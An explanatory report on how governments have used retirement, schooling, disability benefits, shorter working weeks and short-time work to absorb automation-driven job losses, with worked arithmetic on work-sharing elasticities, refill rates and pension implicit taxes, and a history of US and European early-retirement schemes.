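# How societies have used retirement, shorter hours, schooling, short-time work and disability benefits to absorb automation

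## What labor-supply levers are

The average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 by the mid-1940s. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), the economist Wassily Leontief pointed out that this fall, together with longer schooling, removed many millions of working hours from the labor market. Over the same decades, machines reduced the labor needed for each unit of output. In Leontief's view, Americans took part of the gain as free time, so it did not lead to unemployment.

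A labor-supply lever is a policy that governments can use to reduce the number of people seeking work or the hours each person works. The five main ones are earlier retirement, longer schooling, disability benefits, a shorter normal working week, and short-time work, in which a firm cuts hours instead of staff and public insurance replaces part of the lost pay.

Leontief called the old pattern "voluntary" technological unemployment and worried that it had stopped. The normal week was still 41.8 hours in 1977, even after adjusting for longer vacations. If machines kept improving and hours did not fall, Leontief expected technological unemployment to become involuntary. He proposed that government push the working week down again while using taxes and benefits to keep family incomes rising.

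The claim about hours is truer of factories than of the whole economy. Fred Best's *Work Sharing* (1981), a book-length review of such policies, gives a manufacturing week of 40.4 hours in both 1947 and 1978. Over the same years, the average for all private employers fell from 40.3 hours to 35.8, probably because part-time jobs spread, especially in shops. The book's opening chapter, *The History and Current Relevance of Work Sharing* (1981), estimates that work took up about 67% of an American man's life in 1900 and 57% in 1980. But life expectancy rose from 48 years to 68, so the years spent at work rose from roughly 32 to 39.

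Almost fifty years after Leontief's article, the factory week is 40.5 hours and US unemployment is 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October. The involuntary phase has not appeared in the official unemployment rate. People may have kept finding new work, or they may have left the labor force by other routes, and both could be partly true.

### The five levers

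Each lever applies at a different point in a person's working life or week. In the table, "participation" means the share of working-age adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Lever | What it changes | How US statistics classify the person |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier retirement | Participation at the end of working life | Outside the labor force |
| Longer schooling | Participation at the start of working life | Outside the labor force, unless the student works or looks for work |
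| Disability benefits | Participation, by way of health status | Outside the labor force, unless the person works or looks for work |
| Shorter normal week | Normal hours | Employed |
| Short-time work, such as Germany's Kurzarbeit | Hours during a slump | Employed, if the person still works some hours |

Best cut the field differently. The book groups 17 policies into four categories according to the tool a government would use:

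- subsidies for working less, which take in pensions, student aid, sabbaticals and short-time pay
- limits on working time, such as overtime rules, a shorter standard week, forced retirement and compulsory schooling
- long-term trades of future pay raises for time off, mostly through the tax treatment of fringe benefits
- voluntary trades of current pay for time by individual workers

Retirement and schooling each appear twice, because a government can either pay people to stay out of work or require them to. Disability benefits have no separate entry, and the closest one is welfare and income maintenance.

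Most of these policies exist mainly for reasons other than reducing the labor supply, so their stated aims don't reliably show which ones count as levers. According to Best, the US Social Security Act of 1935 was primarily about a dignified retirement, but its framers also wanted fewer people looking for jobs. Policymakers in the 1960s openly acknowledged the same motive when they expanded schooling and pensions.

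This report covers the use of labor-supply levers after an automation shock, which is a fall in the demand for some workers' labor because machines or software take over some of their tasks. This task automation may or may not end their jobs. In Leontief's example, handling a million long-distance telephone calls took several thousand switchboard operators in about 1949 and a few dozen in 1979.

In *The Past and Future of Work*, a review of the historical evidence, Schneider and Vipond (2023) describe how economists came to look at tasks. In a model from the early 2000s, machines first take over the routine tasks within an occupation. A later model weighs the labor that machines displace against the new work that technology creates. Displaced workers can lose out even when the two nearly balance. When British bootmaking mechanized in the 19th century, about 150,000 jobs disappeared and 142,000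 new ones appeared, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs.

### The arithmetic

One accounting identity covers all five levers:

**hours demanded = working-age population × participation rate × employment rate × hours per worker**

The employment rate here is the share of the labor force that has a job, so it equals one minus the unemployment rate. US figures for October 2026 give a feel for the sizes. A population of 275.7 million, a participation rate of 61.9% and an employment rate of 95.9% make about 163.6 million people at work. At 34.4 hours each, that is some 5.6 billion hours a week. (The match is rough, since the 34.4 hours come from a separate survey of private employers.)

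In a hypothetical country with 100 million working-age adults, 75 million are in the labor force. The workweek is 40 hours, and employers want 2,850 million hours of work a week. That is enough for 71.25 million jobs, which leaves 3.75 million people, or 5% of the labor force, unemployed.

Now an automation shock cuts demand by 10%, to 2,565 million hours. At 40 hours a week, that is enough work for 64.1 million people, and unemployment rises to 14.5%. It would return to 5% if 7.5 million people left the labor force, or if the week fell to 36 hours.

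| | Labor force (millions) | People with jobs (millions) | Weekly hours | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 75 | 71.25 | 40 | 5% | 71.25% |
| After the shock | 75 | 64.1 | 40 | 14.5% | 64.1% |
| 7.5 million people leave | 67.5 | 64.1 | 40 | 5% | 64.1% |
| Week falls to 36 hours | 75 | 71.25 | 36 | 5% | 71.25% |

The example assumes that employers demand 2,565 million hours of work whatever the government does. This is the lump-of-labor assumption, and it needs testing. A 36-hour week at the old weekly pay raises the hourly wage by about 11%, and employers may respond by wanting fewer hours. The exit route may also depend on how employers respond. If the 7.5 million people who leave are all jobless already, nobody has to replace them. If they all have jobs, the example's result requires employers to fill every vacated job with an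 unemployed person. If employers filled none of those jobs, unemployment would rise to 16.1%, because the same 10.9 million jobless people would be part of a smaller labor force.

### Absorbing and masking

A lever absorbs displaced people when it gives them other work, shared work or a secure income outside work. It masks unemployment when it lowers the unemployment rate by moving jobless people into a category that statisticians do not count as unemployed. Hidden unemployment consists of people who would work if jobs were available but are recorded as retired, disabled or in education.

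The last two rows of the example have the same unemployment rate but little else in common. With a 36-hour week, as many people have jobs as before the shock. They share the loss, each taking home 10% less unless hourly pay rises. With 7.5 million exits, the number of people at work is the same as when unemployment was 14.5%.

Whether the lever absorbed those 7.5 million people or only masked their joblessness depends on what they live on and whether they would take a job, neither of which the identity includes. A 63-year-old who is glad to stop working on a full pension lowers the rate as much as a 50-year-old on a small disability benefit who would go back to work tomorrow. Some cases are mixed, such as someone whose secure benefit replaces the wage but who still wants a job.

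A new label can be enough to mask unemployment. Crowley and Huth, writing about work-sharing programs, recount how a junior Communist Party member was asked in 1979 about joblessness among young people in China. The member replied, tongue in cheek, that there was none, only "youth waiting for employment."

### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The way governments count the unemployed makes masking easy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines unemployed people as those who have no job, are available for work, and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count even if they haven't looked. Everyone else without a job is outside the labor force, and so is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the unemployment rate.

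Attending a training course does not count as actively looking for work, so a displaced worker who enrolls in retraining and stops applying for jobs is no longer counted as unemployed. A student who applies in April for a summer job is also outside the labor force, because she could not start yet.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six measures, U-1 to U-6, of which the official rate is U-3. The three wider ones each add a group:

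- U-4 adds discouraged workers, who have stopped looking because they believe there is no job for them. There were 448,000 in October 2026, which puts U-4 at about 4.4%.
- U-5 adds everyone else who wants a job, is available and has looked within the past year. That brings the rate to about 5.1%.
- U-6 adds people working part time who want full-time work, 4.8 million in October, and comes to about 7.9%.

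Even U-6 would miss much of the five levers' effect. Someone who took early retirement two years ago and has not applied for a job since is not counted in any of the six measures, even if they want to work. A cut from 40 hours to 36 would not show up either, because the Bureau defines part-time work as less than 35 hours.

Asked a broader question, about 6.0 million Americans outside the labor force told the survey in October that they wanted a job. Counting all of them as unemployed would give a rate of about 7.4%, before adding any part-timers. Best cites an even looser measure, the labor economist Eli Ginzberg's estimate that 17 million people outside the labor force in 1977 would look for work if jobs became available. The labor force was then around 100 million. Hidden unemployment has no single correct size because people's answers depend on how good a job they imagine.

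The share of adults with jobs avoids the problem of labels because it does not depend on why a person is not working. In the example, it drops from 71.25% to 64.1% and stays there when 7.5 million people leave the labor force. But it also falls when a population ages or when young people choose to study longer, so a decline is a reason to look further, not proof of masking.

The November 2026 figures for the United States are a small example of how unemployment can fall without job growth when the labor force shrinks. Employers shed 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. One month is weak evidence, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a change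 in payroll jobs of less than about 122,000 as statistically insignificant, and the household survey behind the unemployment rate is noisier still. The yearly decline is less likely to be noise, but it does not necessarily mean that discouraged people stopped looking for work. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points to near-zero net immigration, which means the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

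Governments have deliberately used migration as a lever, as when West Germany paid guest workers to go home in the 1980s. Employers and governments also barred married women from many jobs in the past. Best notes that into the 1960s people commonly said working women might "take jobs away from men who must support their families."

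## When removing labor creates jobs for others

The complaint that working women took jobs from men rests on the lump-of-labor assumption that the amount of work is fixed. All five policies owe some of their appeal to the same assumption. Most economists call it a fallacy, and over decades it clearly is one. But it can be nearly true in a slump or after a wave of layoffs, which is when governments tend to use these policies.

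### The argument over the fallacy

Banks, Blundell and colleagues (2010), in *Releasing Jobs for the Young*, point out that the size of a country's population has no bearing on the share of its people who are out of work. If the amount of work were fixed, countries with more people would have higher unemployment rates. New workers also earn and spend, which adds to the demand for labor. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) extends the point to robots and AI, arguing that job losses in one industry can support growth in others.

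The phrase "lump of labor" goes back to an 1891 article by the British economist David Schloss. The blogger Sandwichman (2016) notes that Schloss used it to criticize workers who deliberately held back their output, though he thought some of their grievances were legitimate. Economists later used it to argue against shorter hours, early retirement, limits on immigration and incentives for mothers to stay at home.

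Some writers have defended the workers' side. Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints a 1917 passage by Robert Hoxie, a scholar of American unions. Hoxie conceded that the economists were right about society as a whole in the long run, but objected that what holds for society as a whole need not hold for a particular group of workers. Walker argues in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* that supporters of work-sharing never assumed a fixed amount of work.

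Walker is right that, logically, advocates of shorter hours don't have to assume a fixed amount of work. A shorter week creates jobs even if total hours fall, as long as they fall by a smaller percentage than hours per worker.

### When the assumption comes close to the truth

In a slump, firms can make more than they can sell. A factory with orders for 1,000 chairs a week needs only the hours it takes to make 1,000 chairs, however many people apply to work there. The economists Layard, Nickell and Jackman renamed the lump-of-labor fallacy the "lump-of-output" fallacy, because early retirement reduces unemployment only if output stays constant. That assumption is a decent approximation while weak spending limits output, but it becomes less accurate as spending recovers.

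Rigid wages have a similar effect. If pay fell freely, jobless people could offer to work for less until employers hired them. *Work Sharing: Why? How? How Not ...* (1985), a paper by the economist Jacques Drèze for the European Commission, explains why this rarely happens. Employers and staff in regular jobs expect the relationship to last, so firms protect existing employees from pay cuts in bad years and can't easily pay newcomers much less. Instead, they hire fewer people. Newcomers had no part in these arrangements and couldn't bargain for a share of the work. Drèze considers this a market failure that gives governments a reason to promote work-sharing in deep recessions.

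Some employers also need a set number of posts filled at all times. A plant that runs day and night, for example, has to hire when shifts get shorter. Drèze found that such plants were the only clear cases of new hiring after the cuts in working hours in Europe at the time. A car factory with two shifts can instead close earlier and make fewer cars.

### The work-sharing formula

When a government shortens the working week, workers usually keep their weekly pay, an arrangement economists call full pay compensation. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) reports that, in studies of individual countries, salaries almost never fall, with Canada as the exception.

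Let *h* be weekly hours and *P* weekly pay, so the hourly wage is *P/h*. Let ε be the size of the wage elasticity of labor demand, which is the percentage by which employers cut the hours they want when the hourly wage rises by 1%. If ε is constant, the total hours that employers want are

H = A × (P/h)^(−ε) = A × P^(−ε) × h^ε

where *A* stands for everything else that affects demand. The number of workers, *N*, is total hours divided by hours per worker. *A* and *P* do not change, so

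**N is proportional to h^(ε − 1)**

A cut in hours adds jobs only if ε, the elasticity of labor demand with respect to hourly cost, is below 1. If a firm with 100 workers shortens its week from 40 hours to 32 and keeps weekly pay the same, it would need 125 workers to maintain its 4,000 hours of work a week. But each hour now costs 25% more, so the firm wants fewer hours.

| Size of wage elasticity (ε) | Total weekly hours | Workers |
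|---|---|---|
| 0 (total hours fixed) | 4,000 | 125 |
| 0.5 | about 3,580 | about 112 |
| 1 | 3,200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | about 2,860 | about 89 |

The top row shows the lump-of-labor assumption. At ε = 0.5, the firm hires 12 people but pays 12% more in total wages for 11% fewer hours of work. The extra money has to come from lower profits, higher prices or a subsidy, and if the firm cannot find it, the 12 jobs may not last.

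*The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand* (Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch, 2014) collects 1,334 estimates of ε from 151 studies. Their mean is 0.55, their median is 0.42, and about 83% lie between 0 and 1. The firm would need 111 workers at the mean and 114 at the median.

These averages are an unreliable guide to the effects of a permanent change in the law. Most of the estimates hold output constant, so they leave out the effect of losing customers when a firm's costs rise. Elasticities are also larger in the long run, when firms have time to buy machines. But Lichter and colleagues found that journals and researchers favor large estimates, so the published average is probably too high.

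The result also depends on how much hourly pay rises when hours are cut. A Dutch study found that a 1% cut in hours raised the hourly wage by about 0.45%, less than half the rise needed to keep total pay unchanged. With that response and ε = 0.5, the firm would need about 119 workers. *The Myth of Worksharing* (Kapteyn, Kalwij and Zaidi, 2000) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. Some economists expected hourly wages to hardly change, while a study of German workers found that higher hourly pay made up for almost all the lost earnings.

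### What shrinks the gain

Some employment costs, mainly recruitment and training, are the same for each worker regardless of hours. Suppose these costs make up a fifth of the firm's spending on labor. A 1% wage rise then raises the full cost of an hour by only 0.8%, so a wage elasticity of 0.5 is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.625 with respect to the full cost. The shorter week still raises the full cost of an hour by 25%, because pay and overhead per person stay the same. The firm therefore needs about 109 workers instead of 112.

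Fixed costs also lower the break-even point. Kapteyn and colleagues describe Booth and Ravallion's "elasticity-share test", in which a cut in hours adds jobs if ε is smaller than the share of wages in total labor cost. If fixed costs are a fifth of labor costs, ε must be below 0.8. Booth and Ravallion judged that the condition held in Britain, but their results for Australia were unclear. Even if workers accept the full 20% cut in pay, a firm with these fixed costs needs about 121 people instead of 125.

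People may also get more done per hour when they work less. If hourly output rises by, for illustration, 5%, a 32-hour week does the work of 33.6 old hours. The firm then needs about 109 workers at ε = 0.5, or 107 once the fixed costs are included. So the productivity gain that makes a shorter week affordable for the employer also means that the shorter week creates fewer jobs. The OECD economist Andrea Garnero (2024) found no studies of how a national cut in normal hours affects productivity, and broader cross-country studies of hours and output have conflicting results.

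Employers can respond to a shorter standard week by using overtime instead of hiring. At $20 an hour and $30 for overtime, a 45-hour worker costs $950 a week when the standard week is 40 hours and $1,000 when it is 35, but one more hour from that worker costs $30 in both cases. Because the shorter standard week raises the cost of each worker but not of an extra hour, a firm that already relies on overtime has a reason to employ fewer people for longer hours.

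The arithmetic so far treats workers as interchangeable, but many are complements, meaning that one person's work creates a need for another's. If a hospital cuts its surgeons' hours and cannot find more surgeons, it runs fewer operations and needs fewer theater nurses. Kapteyn and colleagues credit the economist Richard Freeman with applying this point to work-sharing. If most jobless people are unskilled and a policy removes skilled labor, it could reduce demand for the people it was meant to help.

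When a shorter week cuts a worker's income, the worker may take a second job or a spouse may look for work, and these new job seekers compete with the unemployed. In one simulation of Dutch households, wives increased their hours by just enough to replace the income their husbands had lost.

### What economists' models predict

Economists have built all this into formal models since the 1980s, and few of the models predict many new jobs. In a 1988 model by Lars Calmfors and Michael Hoel, the simple work-sharing result no longer holds once each worker carries a fixed cost and firms can use overtime. Employment clearly rises only if output is fixed and the firm keeps everyone exactly at the new standard week. *Work Sharing, Employment and Shiftwork* (Calmfors and Hoel, 1989) then allows firms to add shifts. Firms tend to run their machines for longer instead of employing more people, and the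 likely result is still a loss of jobs. *Job Sharing and Employment*, a Finnish review, is more hopeful about shifts, because a company that lengthens its opening hours as working hours shorten can spread the cost of its equipment and hold its unit costs down.

The models differ most over wages. Calmfors (1985), in *Work sharing, employment and wages*, assumed that a single powerful union sets pay. Where workers and hours are perfect substitutes and the week is already as short as the union wants, a further cut in hours always raises the hourly wage. If the week is longer than the union wants, the wage could rise or fall, and so could employment.

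Hoel and Vale (1986) used a model without a union, in which firms set pay. Each new hire needs training, and a shorter week gives the firm fewer hours of work in return. Firms therefore raise pay to stop people leaving. But when every firm does so, no worker's pay improves relative to anyone else's, and in the end only higher unemployment makes workers reluctant to quit. The result depends on training costs being the same for every worker, and it fails if they drop in proportion to hours.

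*Employment and distributional effects of restricting working time* (Marimon and Zilibotti, 2000) models an economy in which firms must spend money to fill a vacancy and then bargain with each worker over pay. In the model, cutting the workweek from 40 hours to 35 raises employment by about 0.23% and lowers output by about 9%. Weekly pay falls by about 9% too, so excessive wage demands don't explain the small gain in employment. If the model also lets firms move their capital freely, employment falls.

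Yet in the main version of the model, workers are better off. By collectively withholding hours, they make each hour more valuable, much as a cartel raises prices by cutting output. They would choose a week of about 29 hours for everyone, although each would individually agree to 44. Part of their gain comes out of profits, which may explain why unions keep asking for shorter hours despite little evidence that this creates jobs.

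Under other assumptions, shorter hours can create jobs. In the model of *Reducing Working Hours* (1998), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, a limit on weekly hours raises employment substantially, although wages, productivity and output may fall a lot. The outcome changes dramatically if people with and without jobs have different skills. Batut and colleagues explain that employers with power over their local labor market may keep pay low and hours long. A shorter week with higher hourly pay can then increase employment, at least until those employers offset the higher pay with smaller raises. The same researchers' study of five European reforms found no average gain in jobs.

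### Removing people instead of hours

Early retirement, longer schooling and disability benefits take people out of the workforce entirely. Their effect on other people's employment depends on the refill rate, the share of vacated jobs that employers fill with someone who was out of work. If 100 people leave and the refill rate is 75%, 75 jobless people find work and 25 jobs disappear. Even at a rate of 100%, the number of jobs stays the same and only the people holding them change.

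The refill rate also determines the cost. Suppose each person who leaves receives an allowance equal to one unemployment benefit, and the state saves one benefit for each jobless person hired.

| Refill rate | Jobless people hired per 100 exits | Net cost, in unemployment benefits | Net cost per person hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92 | 8 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 75 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
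| 15% | 15 | 85 | 5.7 |

British officials assumed a replacement rate of 75% in 1982 when they estimated the cost of lowering men's pension age from 65 to 60. Researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies used 50% three years later and stressed that the final cost depended heavily on this rate. Drèze reported rates of 83% in Belgium (excluding dismissals), 92% in Britain and about 95% in France for early-retirement schemes that required employers to find a replacement, and rates as low as 10% or 20% for schemes that did not. Neither set of figures measures the true effect, because firms might have made some of the compulsory hires anyway, and some replacements under the voluntary schemes may have been hired later.

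Drèze defended early retirement more firmly than any other form of work-sharing. A 62-year-old often values a job less than a 22-year-old does. If the older worker will leave for less than the state spends on the younger one's unemployment benefit, the state can pay the older worker to leave and free the job for the younger one at no net cost. But Drèze also identified a limit on work-sharing in general. In a deep recession, many firms keep more staff than they need, so they replace neither workers who leave nor hours that the law removes. Growing firms would hire, but they are a minority in a slump and resist shorter hours. Weak demand therefore lowers the refill rate as well as making work scarce.

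Somebody must also pay for those who leave. In the hypothetical country from the earlier example, with 64.1 million people at work and 7.5 million exits, paying each leaver half the average wage would cost nearly 6% of all wages. If employers bore the whole cost and ε were 0.5, they would cut about 1.8 million jobs. If the state paid, its net cost would be lower by whatever it would have spent on those people had they been unemployed, which might be most of the cost or very little.

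Layard, Nickell and Jackman doubted that any gain would last. With fewer job seekers, wages and prices rise faster, and a government that wants to control inflation lets unemployment drift back to its old rate, leaving the country with fewer jobs and less output. Their argument is strongest when unemployment is near the lowest rate that stable inflation allows, and weakest in a slump, when unemployment is well above that rate.

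### When the shock is automation

In February 1979 a British MP, Mr. Atkins, urged the government to open its early-retirement scheme to men of 60. He suggested that this would provide thousands of jobs for younger people, and that "the rapid development of microcomputer technology" made the need more urgent. The second point weakens the first, because if a computer can do the retiring clerk's work, the employer has no reason to hire a young clerk.

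Suppose that software cuts the labor needed at the 100-worker firm by 10%, from 4,000 hours to 3,600. If ten people retire early, the firm hires nobody and the refill rate is zero. If 15 retire, it hires five. Even when the firm hires nobody, early retirement may still do some good by saving ten other workers from dismissal. Several of the schemes Drèze described allowed for this by exempting employers who could show that they had surplus staff. But this helps only people who already work at the firm, and only if the firm would otherwise have dismissed workers instead of waiting for them to leave.

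A shorter week fits the problem more closely. At 36 hours, 100 people supply the 3,600 hours that the firm still needs. But if workers keep their full weekly pay, each hour costs 11% more. With a labor demand elasticity (ε) of 0.5, the firm then keeps about 95 workers, so the shorter week saves five of the ten threatened jobs. At ε = 1.2, the firm would keep 88, two fewer than if the week had stayed at 40 hours.

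Automation may well raise ε, because employers have more reason to buy the software when an hour of labor costs more. Lichter and colleagues found that labor demand is more sensitive to wages for low-skilled workers and has become more sensitive over time, possibly because of technical progress and globalization. An elasticity from the 1980s could therefore overstate the benefits of a shorter week in an office where AI can already do much of the work.

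Drèze defended work-sharing for recessions, after which the old jobs would come back. He imagined a community that runs its own factory, and expected its members to share the work during a slump and bring in some young people part time. But if the factory would need very different skills after the slump, the community would have little reason to train young people for the old jobs and would mostly find them something else to do.

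A government could instead encourage workers to leave occupations that have not been automated, where employers would want to replace them. But a retiring electrician opens a job for a displaced bookkeeper only if the bookkeeper can do electrical work.

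## Pensions and early retirement as a way out of work

In the 1920s, American unions and social reformers called for pensions as an answer to mechanization, complaining that industry was throwing older workers on the "industrial scrap heap". A representative at the Ohio labor federation's 1921 convention wanted state pensions so that these workers would not end their days in charitable institutions. Ciafone's *The Industrial Scrap Heap* traces this argument from union halls to the Social Security Act of 1935, which created the national old-age pension.

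The Linotype, a keyboard machine that set type, eliminated three or four of every five typesetting jobs, according to a 1929 Bureau of Labor Statistics report. Newspapers were growing fast enough to employ most of the displaced printers, but the older ones tended to move to less skilled work or take the union's pension if they could get it.

Many workers blamed the speed at which employers ran the machines more than the machines themselves. Employers wanted young people who could keep up. A New York State commission found that 89% of manufacturers discriminated against applicants past middle age, and 59% refused to accept applications from older workers. By 1929 a committee under President Herbert Hoover was treating "technological" unemployment as a new problem, separate from the business cycle.

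In the Depression of the 1930s, pensions also became a way to free jobs for others. The Townsend Plan, a popular proposal, would have paid a generous monthly sum to every American over 60. It would have required recipients to stop working and spend all the money within the month. The movement's motto was "Youth for Work, Age for Leisure."

The Social Security Act was far more modest, but the same idea influenced it. A member of the committee that designed it described a plan to "take men out of the labor market when they were superannuated," meaning too old for their jobs. The historians William Graebner and Benjamin Hunnicutt argue that the drafters were mainly concerned with unemployment, whereas in Best's account a dignified retirement came first and reducing unemployment second. Hunnicutt also argues that President Franklin Roosevelt used pensions to placate unions that wanted a 30-hour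 week.

The Act also penalized people who went on working. Under the 1935 text, a pensioner lost a month's benefit for every month of regular employment after 65. Congress softened the rule in 1939, before the first monthly payments, so that pensioners lost their whole benefit only if they earned $15 or more a month in jobs that Social Security covered. A person with a $22 benefit who took a job at $100 a month lost benefits equal to 22% of the new wage. If the job paid $20 a month, that person ended up $2 a month worse off than if they hadn't worked.

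### Retirement before Social Security

In *The Evolution of Retirement*, Costa (1998) offers an alternative to the scrap-heap account, using census records to show that American men had been retiring in growing numbers since 1880. The share of men aged 65 and over in the labor force fell from 78% in 1880 to 65% in 1900, 58% in 1930 and under 20% in 1990. By 1940, when monthly Social Security payments began, 58% of the decline between 1880 and 1990 had already happened.

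That last figure depends heavily on the 1930s. In Costa's series, participation fell from 58% to 43.5% between 1930 and 1940, about a quarter of the decline over the full 110 years. The Depression was destroying jobs then, and states were expanding their pensions for the elderly poor, which 22% of people over 65 received by 1940. If the count stops in 1930, only about a third of the decline came before the national pension, though that is still a large share.

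Costa's main explanation is that more people could afford to stop working. Around 1870, about a fifth of older men had enough wealth to pay themselves $231 a year for ten years, in 1917 dollars. By the early 1920s, 40% to 50% could have paid themselves $616 a year. Records of Union army veterans, who received the first large American pension, also show that extra money substantially increased retirement in 1900 and 1910. The effect weakened later in the century, so Costa doesn't think income is the whole explanation.

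Costa is skeptical that machines pushed older men out of work, because that explanation contrasts factories with a rural past in which old men always had something useful to do. Older men's labor force participation fell most steeply in big cities, but it also fell on farms and in small towns. It fell in Britain, France and Germany too, and the British decline did not speed up after the first state pensions in 1909.

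But Costa accepts part of the reformers' case. In a 1930 study of 224 American factories, 71 had a maximum hiring age, and the others rarely hired anyone over 50. Older workers were no more likely than younger ones to become unemployed, but they had more trouble finding another job, and a long spell without work greatly raised the odds that they would retire within ten years. Costa infers that older people who lose a job retire if they can't find a satisfactory one and can afford not to take a worse one. On this view, a man might lose his job to a machine, but his savings or pension would determine whether he kept looking for another.

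Social Security had a clearer effect on when people retired. Between 1900 and 1920 the chance of retiring rose smoothly with age. By the 1940s and 1950s it jumped at 65, the pension age. In 1961 Congress let men claim a reduced benefit at 62. A second jump then appeared at that age, and by 1990 it was larger than the one at 65.

### How the European schemes worked

From the 1970s, as unemployment rose, several European countries paid people to leave work years before the normal pension age. The schemes differed in who funded them and in whether the employer had to hire a replacement.

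| Scheme | Earliest age | Income until the normal pension | Who paid | Replacement hire required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, through unemployment | 59, later 57 | Unemployment benefit, often with a top-up, then a pension from 60 | Unemployment and pension insurance, with the employer | No |
| West Germany, pre-retirement law, 1984–88 | 58 | At least 65% of gross pay | Employer, with a partial refund | Only for the refund |
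| France, guaranteed income, 1972–83 | 60 | 70% of gross pay | Unemployment insurance | No |
| France, solidarity contracts, 1982–83 | 55 | About 70% of gross pay | Unemployment insurance and the state | Yes |
| Netherlands, VUT, from the 1970s | Usually 60 to 62 | About 80% of gross pay | Employers and workers in each industry | Usually not |
| Belgium, prepension, from the 1970s | 60, later 58 or less | Unemployment benefit plus a supplement | Unemployment insurance and the employer | Usually |
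| Finland, unemployment tunnel | 53 before 1997, 59 by 2015 | Unemployment benefit, and in the early version a pension from 60 | Mainly public insurance | No |

In West Germany, the main route to early retirement was through unemployment. From 1957, a person who had been jobless for a year could draw an old-age pension at 60 instead of 65. Firms with too many staff routinely used this rule. They agreed with a worker on a dismissal at 59, the worker drew unemployment benefit for a year, often with a top-up from the firm, and the pension began at 60 with no deduction for starting early. In 1987 the government extended unemployment benefit to 32 months for older people, so workers could leave this way as early as 57 and four months.

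Under the 1984 law, the employer paid the early retiree, and the federal labor office refunded 35% of the cost only if an unemployed person took over the job. Parliament let the law lapse after 1988, but workers could still retire early by way of unemployment.

France's first scheme covered workers who lost their jobs at 60 or later, and from 1977 it also covered people who resigned. The solidarity contracts lowered the age to 55, and a firm that signed one had to replace the people who left. Prime Minister Pierre Mauroy campaigned for them in Lille in September 1981. *Introduction and Summary* (Gruber, Milligan and Wise, 2010) reprints a speech in which he asked older workers to retire at 55, with heads held high, so that their sons and daughters could have jobs. A separate allowance remained for older people who lost their jobs in restructurings, and in 1983 the normal pension age fell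 to 60.

Unions and employers wrote the Dutch early-exit scheme, the VUT (*vervroegde uittreding*), into their industry agreements. People usually qualified after about ten years in the industry, and they kept building up their later pension as if they were still working. A levy on current wages paid for the benefits. Workers who stayed on past the qualifying age got nothing extra.

Under Belgium's prepension scheme, the employer dismissed the worker, who then drew unemployment benefit without having to look for a job. The employer added half the difference between that benefit and the worker's old take-home pay. The firm normally had to hire an unemployed person, but firms in difficulty could get an exemption and use the scheme for workers in their early fifties. Prepensioners could drop out of the standard unemployment count even though they drew unemployment benefit.

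In the mid-1990s, a Finn who lost a job at 53 could draw unemployment benefit until 60, then an unemployment pension until the old-age pension began at 65. People called this route, which could last twelve years, the unemployment tunnel. *Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement* (Yashiro, Kyyrä and colleagues, 2021) describes how successive governments raised the entry age, to 55 in 1997 and later to 57, 58 and 59. Each time, the age at which Finns suddenly became more likely to lose their jobs rose too.

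That pattern suggests that many people who entered the tunnel could have kept working. Tomi Kyyrä and Hanna Pesola found that raising the entry age from 55 to 57 added seven months of employment over the following ten years. They found no significant rise in disability claims, so people did not seem to be switching to that benefit instead. In December 2020 the government announced that it would abolish the extended benefit for people born in 1965 or later.

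### The implicit tax on work

These schemes attracted people partly because they replaced so much pay, but a generous pension does not by itself punish a person for working longer. What matters is how much pension the person loses by delaying. Economists call this the implicit tax on work. Pension wealth is the present value of all the pension payments a person can expect, and

**implicit tax = (pension wealth if the person stops now − pension wealth if the person works one more year) ÷ earnings in that year**

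Suppose a 60-year-old earns €40,000 and expects to live to 82. She can retire now on €24,000 a year or next year on €24,600. Retiring now gives her 22 payments, or €528,000, and waiting gives her 21 larger payments, or €516,600. Working the extra year therefore costs her €11,400 of pension, an implicit tax of 28.5% on that year's earnings. The tax rises to about 37% if she discounts future money at 3% a year, because she gives up the earliest payment. At that discount rate, her pension would have to grow by about 6.5% for each year of delay to eliminate the tax, but it grows by 2.5%.

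A scheme like the VUT penalised work much more heavily. A Dutch worker on €40,000 who could leave at 60 on 80% of pay gave up €32,000 by working another year and got no higher pension later. The implicit tax was 80%, so the year's work brought in only €8,000 more than retiring, before income tax. Because workers also paid contributions that retirees did not, the true rate could exceed 100%. The economists Jonathan Gruber and David Wise put it at 141% for a typical Dutch worker of 60 in the 1990s, which means that working made the person poorer.

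Gruber and Wise led a comparison of eleven countries, published in 1999. The researchers calculated the implicit tax rate at each age from the earliest retirement age to 69 and added up the rates. A 90% tax in each of ten years, for example, gives a total of 9. They then compared the totals with the share of men aged 55 to 65 who were out of the labor force.

| Country | Sum of yearly implicit tax rates | Men aged 55–65 out of the labor force |
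|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9.2 | 59% |
| Belgium | 8.9 | 67% |
| Netherlands | 8.3 | 58% |
| France | 7.3 | 60% |
| Germany | 3.5 | 48% |
| Japan | 1.7 | 22% |
| United States | 1.6 | 37% |

The relationship is strong, but it comes from only eleven countries, and causation could run both ways. A government whose steelworkers and miners were already losing their jobs had a reason to make early pensions generous. Gruber and colleagues describe how the project's second phase addressed this by comparing individuals' retirement decisions with the incentives each person faced. It found that changing pension rules would have large effects on how many older people worked.

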